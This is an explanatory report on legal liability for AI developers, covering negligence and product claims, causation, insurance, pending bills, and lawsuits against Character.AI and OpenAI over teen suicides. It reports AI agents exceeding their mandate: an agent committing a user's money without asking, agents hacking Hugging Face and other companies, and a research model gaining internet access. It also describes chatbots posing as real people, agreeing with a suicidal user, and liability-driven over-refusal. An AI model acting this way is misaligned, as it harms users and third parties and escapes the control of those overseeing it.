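The claims against a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models, depend on how the harm happened. An agent is a model that plans and carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a web browser.

| What happens | Likely claims | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A model harms its own user, for example with dangerous medical advice | Negligence; defective design; failure to warn | The lab says the output is speech, not a product |
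| A user harms others with a model's help | Negligence; defective design; public nuisance if a government sues | The user chose to commit the crime |
| An agent does harm that nobody asked for | Negligent supervision; defective design | Nobody intended or specifically foresaw the act |

To win on negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the lab was careless, for example by skipping a test or ignoring reports of dangerous behavior. Juries often judge care by what others in the industry do. The RAND report therefore suggests that developers who want higher standards should publish their safety methods, since a lab will struggle to call a safeguard excessive once its rivals use it.

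Public nuisance would suit a city seeking to recover the cost of policing widespread AI-assisted fraud, but the gun cases show how uncertain that claim is. Ohio's highest court allowed it against gunmakers in 2002, but the state legislature later abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of products, as the court confirmed in 2024.

Agents can also harm the people they work for. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros. He could argue that a well-designed agent would have asked him before committing his money.

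### When the agent breaks the law

In 2026 several labs disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists some of the cases. About 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems four times during testing, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

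In these cases the lab could not blame a customer, because it had both built the models and was running them. A victim could argue that the lab failed to contain the models. But many states do not let people recover purely financial losses in a negligence suit, so a company that spent money investigating a break-in might also have to show damage to its property.

Criminal law has a larger gap. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that nobody may be responsible under current law when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

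One possible solution is to treat the agent as an employee. An employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it supervised them carefully. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, and software with no legal duties cannot commit one. It therefore proposes that the law give agents duties of their own.

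Yao would instead apply existing rules, chosen according to how the human and the agent worked together. If the user controlled each step, ordinary product law would apply. If the agent departed from its assignment, Yao would look to strict product liability, comparing the agent to an employee on a private errand, for whose actions the employer is not liable. The log of the interaction would show where the agent departed from its instructions. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would also use the system's behavior as evidence. It would treat the system's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent and its safeguards as a measure of care, then trace both back to the people who built, deployed or used the system.

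A California law, AB 316, already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove carelessness or a defect.

### Is a model a product, or speech?

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and the standard legal summary defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption. Courts have struggled to decide whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments.

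In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims in 2025 over defects in the app but not over the ideas expressed in it. The two may be hard to separate, since a model's design largely determines what it writes. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a chatbot can change after its launch, so a plaintiff may first have to show which version caused the injury.

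Developers can also invoke the First Amendment, arguing that users have a right to receive what a model writes. The judge in *Garcia* said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Even if it is speech, its protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals, which an AI developer is unlikely to do.

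Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, probably protects AI labs less, because their models generate the answers.

### Proving that a safer model would have helped

A plaintiff with a design claim usually has to propose a safer alternative design. In a gun case, an expert can show the court the missing part. An AI model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the one that produced a bad answer. A plaintiff suing an AI developer could instead propose a safeguard, such as more training in refusing dangerous requests, a filter that screens them, or a rule that an agent must ask before spending money. If another lab already used that safeguard, that would be strong evidence that it was practical.

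In one respect AI plaintiffs might be better off than gun owners, because an expert can run the same conversation again. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer in 30 of 1,000 runs and a version with the safeguard does so in 3. For a person who received that answer, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is about

1 − 3/30 = 90 percent

That chance is well above the more-likely-than-not standard used in civil cases. If the safer version still gives the answer 20 times, the chance falls to 33 percent and the claim fails. The test works only if the lab has kept the old model and the conversation. It also doesn't show whether the person would have acted differently after a better answer.

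A jury would also have to weigh what other users would lose from the safeguard against the injury in the case. A filter that blocks nearly all questions about poisons, for example, would turn away toxicologists and worried parents.

### When a user commits the crime

A criminal's decision sometimes breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Courts often ask whether the risk of that crime was what made the conduct careless. If a lab's own tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the lab would struggle to argue that a biological attack made with the model's help was unforeseeable.

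New York's highest court refused to hold gunmakers responsible in *Hamilton* partly because they had no relationship with the criminals and no good way to control them. A lab that runs its model on its own servers, by contrast, receives every request, can search for signs of danger and can close an account. Once it has been warned about a particular user, the argument that it has a duty to act is much stronger than it would be for a gunmaker whose product has passed through several sellers. The lab can still argue that the criminal would have found the same information elsewhere.

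Foreseeability is harder to establish when a model fails in a way nobody predicted. Some scholars say courts should ask only whether that general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test could establish a duty of care, but notes that it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between developer and user.

A lab gives up most of its control over a model when it releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run a copy and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. Manufacturers are generally not liable for substantial alterations they could not have foreseen. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, keeps that rule in a model bill on product liability, which treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". Since people are known to strip safeguards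 from open models, developers would often remain liable. The Glock suits also raise the issue of foreseeable alteration.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) is stricter. For five years after releasing a model's weights, the developer would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or its derivatives. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Few companies could accept that risk, so the bill might end open releases of the most capable models, which many researchers and small firms rely on.

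### The case for liability

Supporters of liability argue that it gives a company a financial reason to look for dangers before release (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Liability also leaves the choice of safeguard to the lab, which knows its model better than a legislator does. The approach appeals to some opponents of regulation, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who have both argued that existing liability law works better than new rules.

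Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that centuries-old tort rules were flexible enough for AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Weil offered the most developed version of the argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ordinary damages cannot deter the worst disasters, because a company that causes one will be bankrupt, and there may be no working court to hear the case. Weil therefore wants courts to penalize companies for that risk before a disaster happens. When a model causes a smaller injury in a way that could have been catastrophic, the victim could win punitive damages based on the danger the company had created. Current law usually requires malice or recklessness for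 punitive damages, but Weil's proposal would not.

In simplified form, the award in each such case would be

*punitive damages* = (*q* × *H*) / *m*

where *q* is the chance that the company's conduct would cause a catastrophe too large to compensate, *H* is the loss it would cause, and *m* is the number of smaller, compensable cases that the same danger is likely to produce. Take an invented model with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and four expected near-misses. The expected loss is $100 million, so each near-miss should cost the company $25 million on top of the victim's actual damages.

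The proposal is sound as economics but would be hard to carry out. A jury can't reliably tell whether a risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that choice changes the award tenfold. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards more than nine times the actual damages will satisfy the Constitution. If the victim in the example lost $2 million, the award would exceed that ratio. And when a near-miss hurts nobody, there is no plaintiff to bring a suit.

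### The case against

Under any liability rule, a lab worth $100 billion has the same amount to lose whether it causes $100 billion or $1 trillion of damage, so liability gives it no added reason to prevent damage beyond $100 billion. Bryco's owner chose to be judgment-proof, but a lab could become judgment-proof without intending to if it caused a large enough disaster. Weil proposes punitive damages and mandatory insurance to address this.

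Proving causation will be expensive even for smaller harms, and victims may lose good claims because the lab holds the records. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the lab was careless, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

Opponents also say that liability would slow American companies down. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that a federal liability bill would set back both AI and the economy, and Republican senators at the September hearing talked mostly about staying ahead of China. A better version of this objection is that a lab captures only part of the value of a model that helps cure a disease or teaches a child to read. If the lab has to pay for all the harm, it may hold back models that would have helped people overall.

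The objection that lawsuits encourage defensive design is the one most likely to prove right in ordinary use. Because people harmed by a model can sue but people it refused to help usually cannot, a cautious company will make its model refuse too much, especially on medical, legal and mental-health questions. Lawsuits can also discourage testing, since a lab's records of a danger may become evidence against it, as happened with Remington's program to design a safer rifle.

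### What insurers could add

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent accidents it would have to pay for. It can inspect a company, charge more for risky behavior, refuse coverage or fund safety research. But insurance also makes customers less careful, since someone else will pay, an effect called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts outweigh this effect.

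Trout finds little to gain for small risks and ordinary product accidents, where market pressure already adds to the threat of lawsuits, and the most to gain for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout puts frontier labs in the second group because they are racing for market share, cannot keep the benefits of safety research to themselves and are often run by overconfident founders. A disaster at one lab would also damage every other lab's reputation.

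Insurers are unlikely to provide this discipline by default, because their policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout recommends a narrow law requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialized insurer, ideally one owned by its policyholders. The law would bar a lab from using its own insurance subsidiary. A broad mandate covering routine risks would work less well. Trout also favors pairing the insurance with liability that does not depend on fault.

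The author works for an AI underwriting company, though the company did not fund the research. The argument for a mutual insurer is persuasive because labs would pay for each other's mistakes and so have a reason to monitor one another. The argument is weaker on pricing, because insurers can look to nuclear accidents and terrorism for guidance but have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set premiums.

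### The bills

None of the federal proposals below appears to have become law.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Effect on liability | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senators Dick Durbin (D) and Josh Hawley (R) | Creates a federal right to sue over defective AI | Introduced September 2025; no further by August 2026 |
| RISE Act | Senator Cynthia Lummis (R) | Limited immunity in return for disclosure | Introduced 2025 |
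| Trump America AI Act | Senator Marsha Blackburn (R) | Duty of care; repeals Section 230 after two years | Draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Audits and penalties; overrides state AI laws for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy (D) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Introduced October 2026 |
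| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Developers liable even if they took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | State senator Bill Cunningham (D) | Immunity for mass-casualty harms, on conditions | In committee, April 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI systems count as products by classifying them as products. A plaintiff could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect, and the bill would restrict unfair liability waivers, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. It would override state law only where the two conflict (Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The Transparency Coalition, a supporter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, noted that product law already covers everything from car brakes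 to aspirin. The committee's summary of the *AI LEAD Act* defines AI broadly enough to include software that only makes recommendations, so the bill would reach far beyond frontier labs.

The year's hacking incidents prompted other federal proposals. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Hawley and Murphy bill covers both the developers and the operators of agents. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

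Trahan had earlier joined Obernolte on a draft that combined safety duties with limits on state laws. According to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers would have to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It also had opponents in industry, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers doubted it would leave committee.

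Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill, which would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. They had published no text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks, so it was unclear whether ordinary state tort suits would still be allowed. Blackburn's draft expressly preserves common law (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes (2026).

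### Immunity in exchange for safety

Some bills would protect AI developers from lawsuits in exchange for better conduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes the idea that companies can be more open about dangers and accept outside audits if they don't have to fear that their own disclosures will be used against them.

The RISE Act's immunity for AI developers is narrow. It covers errors only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI, and only if the developer publishes a description of the model and its key design specifications (PYMNTS). According to the text of the *RISE Act* from Senator Lummis' office, those specifications include the hidden instructions a model receives and the guidance given to the people who rate its answers. The professional can still catch the AI's mistakes and can still be sued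 for missing them.

Illinois SB 3444 goes much further. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. Under its central rule, quoted in The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*, a developer is not liable for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. The developer must also publish safety and transparency reports. Futurism's *Not Our Problem* reports that the shield would apply even if criminals used a model to make chemical or nuclear weapons. It also quotes OpenAI's argument that such bills help avoid a patchwork of state rules. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* notes that OpenAI had until then mostly fought restrictive bills.

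No one seems to have published a detailed comparison of these bills with the 2005 gun law. The Illinois bill attaches conditions to immunity, whereas Congress gave gunmakers immunity without requiring safety measures in exchange. But the Illinois immunity is broader in one respect. Gunmakers can still be sued over a defective gun that fires with no crime involved, while an AI developer could escape liability for a disaster that its model caused by itself. A developer that was merely careless might not be liable for thousands of deaths, even though it would be liable for a single one.

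A lab could pay for many accidents that kill a hundred people, so the threat of having to pay could deter it. That threat would also make it buy insurance. If Illinois removed the threat, labs would have much less reason to join the kind of insurer that Trout recommends. Supporters could say that this gives up little deterrence because no lab could pay for such a disaster anyway, but that is true only of the very largest harms.

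## How AI companies have changed their products after being sued

Families of people harmed by chatbots have sued AI companies without waiting for Congress to pass the bills before it. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, in October 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Each family had lost a teenage son to suicide. Both companies soon changed how their products treat teenagers and people in distress, far faster than Ruger or Remington changed a gun. It is hard to show that the suits caused these changes, because regulators, legislators and reporters were pressing the same companies in the same months.

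These suits, and nearly all of those filed since, concern harm to individual users. No court has tried a claim over the worst harms people fear from frontier models, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with bots that play celebrities or fictional characters, including ones that users invent. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and died in February 2024. Garcia alleged that he had become addicted to the app and did not understand that the bots were not real.

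Garcia complained partly about what the bots wrote, including sexual role-play with a child, and partly about how the company had built the app. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) describes the design complaints. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. She also alleged that its bots stuttered, wrote "uhm" and displayed the dots that show someone typing, and that many insisted they were real people and some posed as therapists.

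In May 2025 the judge let nearly all of the claims proceed, though she limited the product liability claims to the app's design. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk. In *Hamilton*, the court had found that the gunmakers owed no such duty.

Google also remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had documented dangers in the model on which Character.AI was based, and that Google supplied computing services tailored to the startup. The judge held that this could amount to aiding and abetting. Google could pay a large award that the startup probably could not.

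Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would encourage more suits, which might eventually fail or might overrun the AI industry. No jury tested Garcia's claims. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not disclose the terms (Associated Press, 2026).

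### What Character.AI changed

| Date | Suits and rulings | Character.AI's changes | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | | App loses its rating as suitable from age 12 | |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Crisis-line pop-up; notice after an hour of use | Press coverage of Setzer's death |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue | Separate, stricter model for teenagers | Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
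| March 2025 | | Weekly activity reports for parents | |
| May 2025 | Garcia's suit survives | | |
| September 2025 | Colorado and New York families sue | | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry; Senate hearing |
| October 2025 | | Announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s, with age checks | California chatbot law; Senate bill to ban companion bots for minors |
| November 2025 | | The ban takes effect | |
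| January 2026 | Settlements; Kentucky sues | | |

Garcia's filing could not have prompted the first changes. The age rating changed two months before she sued. The company announced the pop-up within about a day of the suit, so its engineers must have built it earlier, although they may have known that a suit or a news story was coming.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the largest change and the one most likely to have resulted from litigation. From late October 2025, the company limited teenagers to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and it ended such chat entirely by November 25. It attributed the decision to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cited pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits.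 Several families were suing Character.AI, so, like Ruger and Glock, it had good reason not to say that it was correcting a defect.

The dates fit the political explanation at least as well as the legal one. The ban came a year after Garcia sued and five months after the ruling, but only about six weeks after the Senate hearing and two weeks after California's governor signed the chatbot law. The law requires operators of companion bots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets injured users sue.

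In August 2025, Meta said it would train its bots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers, although no family seems to have sued it over a chatbot-linked suicide by then. The announcement came after Reuters exposed internal rules that had allowed romantic chats with children. In October, Meta announced parental controls. Bad press and the threat of regulation could therefore produce similar changes without a suit of this kind.

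But the suits also helped create the political pressure. Garcia (2025) and Adam Raine's father both testified at the Senate hearing, and legislators learned about the dangers largely from people who were suing. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company "take responsibility in this manner". He had an interest in crediting the litigation, though he was also praising his opponent.

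Advertisers do not appear to have demanded the ban. Character.AI had begun selling advertisements in mid-2025, and EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* warned that the ban could make it harder for advertisers to reach young people. The cost of the ban is hard to estimate. The company's chief executive at the time said that under 10 percent of users had given an age below 18, but children can lie about their age.

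The ban also left parts of the app open to minors. In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General complained that minors could still use Stories, a feature that the state said could produce explicit and romantic scenes between bots.

### A defendant that ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were probably not the main cause, because the company would have lost money without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration, reports that computing cost the company $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

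As in Bryco's bankruptcy, a family that sues Character.AI later over an old injury may find little left to collect. The company had more than $50 million in debt (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). It asked the court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December it chose a buyer for the app, with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license and other assets. The app buyer's bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

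The buyer has said it will maintain the app's safety standards, and the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that accounts belonging to under-18s will not transfer. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted firmer terms, but *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of their nine conditions in the standard sale contract. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. Whether the ban on teenagers lasts will depend on the new owner and on regulators' willingness to monitor it.

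### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, who was 16, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents blamed several features of GPT-4o, the model he used, including its memory of past chats, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with him. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations.

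OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use and got around its safeguards. Remington and SIG Sauer also blamed the user, but a chatbot maker has a complete record of the conversations. That record can help either side, since it may include both the warnings and the model's failures. Neither this case nor the later suits against OpenAI seem to have reached a verdict.

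| Date | Suits | OpenAI's changes | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | | Reminders to take breaks; GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | Users demand GPT-4o back |
| Late August 2025 | The Raines sue | Promises parental controls and better handling of long chats | Press coverage of Adam's death |
| September 2025 | | Parental controls, with alerts about possible self-harm | FTC inquiry; Senate hearing |
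| October 2025 | | Model update for users in distress | California chatbot law |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits | | |
| January and February 2026 | | Software to estimate users' ages; GPT-4o withdrawn from ChatGPT | |

OpenAI had started work on these problems before the Raines sued. On August 4, three weeks before the filing, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependence, and said it was consulting doctors. But Garcia had sued ten months earlier, so OpenAI may have been trying to avoid a similar suit.

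The link between the lawsuit and the parental controls is stronger. OpenAI promised the controls on the day the Raines sued and released them five weeks later. It said it was already working on them, which is plausible, but the suit and the publicity around it probably determined the timing. No public document shows how much each contributed.

OpenAI's customers, like gun owners, pushed in the opposite direction from the lawsuits. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users protested that they had lost a friendlier companion, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That may be the whole reason, but GPT-4o was also the model that many plaintiffs blamed. While OpenAI was tightening its rules for teenagers, it was loosening them for adults. *Inside Character.AI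 and OpenAI's Policy Changes* notes that OpenAI reaffirmed plans to let adults generate erotic content while it was improving its handling of distress.

The suits have continued and broadened. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI after her son, a ChatGPT user, killed her and himself. It is one of the few suits over harm to someone other than the user. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who said the chatbot had encouraged his mania. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

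Other lawsuits concern medical advice to adults, whom parental controls would not have protected. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

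### Did the changes make the models safer?

OpenAI published the most detailed figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It tested its updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and an automated grader found that 91 percent of the answers met OpenAI's standard, up from 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. The share that did not meet the standard fell by about three-fifths. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on 630 answers found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new model.

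These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and built the grader. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only about 71 to 77 percent of the time. The test also measured only the model's answers, not their effects on users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, so even a low failure rate could affect many of them.

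An outside test gave a less favorable result. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and similar subjects to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. The group judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's. OpenAI replied that the group had tested the version sold to software developers, and had done so before the October update. Both points are fair, and chance might explain the gap of 11 answers. But the test suggests that the first GPT-5 was not clearly safer than GPT-4o on these subjects.

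Character.AI's earlier safeguards did poorly in a 2025 test by two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. After the company had given teenagers a separate model, the groups' researchers spent 50 hours using accounts registered to children and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The groups had no earlier count for comparison, so the safeguards may still have helped. No one seems to have published a similar test since the ban. Such a test would also have to measure how many children get past the age check.

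### Safety measures that no suit prompted

OpenAI and Anthropic made larger and costlier changes in 2026 for reasons other than lawsuits. In May, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier models and the European Union's AI code (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy required a pause. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, though the break-in had made them more urgent.

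A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training has since run without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also began requiring safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough) and a review before each model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives some idea of how much compute the monitoring uses.

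Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The training delay may have little effect, since the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

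The companies attributed the changes to internal rules, security incidents, new laws and their own judgment, not to lawsuits. Fear of future liability could still have played a part, though no plaintiff had to win anything before the companies acted. OpenAI knew that its agents had harmed another company, and both labs were preparing to sell shares to investors who would ask about such risks.

The two sets of changes barely overlap. Chatbot makers sued by families changed how their products treat vulnerable users, while the voluntary measures concern hacking, containment and the pace of training. This would be expected if lawsuits mainly affect harms that have already produced victims who can sue. A simpler explanation that also fits is that companies respond to whatever has most recently gone wrong.

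A company can change measures it adopted voluntarily. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the policy that had required it to pause. Smith & Wesson's agreement gave governments at least a theoretical power to enforce its terms, but outsiders generally cannot make OpenAI keep an internal rule.

### Liability in the companies' filings

Large public companies tell investors that AI could expose them to lawsuits. Alphabet, Google's parent, warned in its 2024 annual report that unintended consequences of its AI tools might lead to claims and lawsuits. Microsoft, which the Adams estate also sued, lists liability among the risks of developing and using AI. These warnings are weak evidence that the threat of lawsuits deters them, because companies name almost every risk they can think of to protect themselves from suits by shareholders.

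Character Technologies said in bankruptcy court that high costs, potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators had together left it unable to generate enough cash. An ordinary verdict would matter much less to a frontier lab. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). An award as large as Brandon Maxfield's $50.9 million would equal less than seven hours of that revenue.
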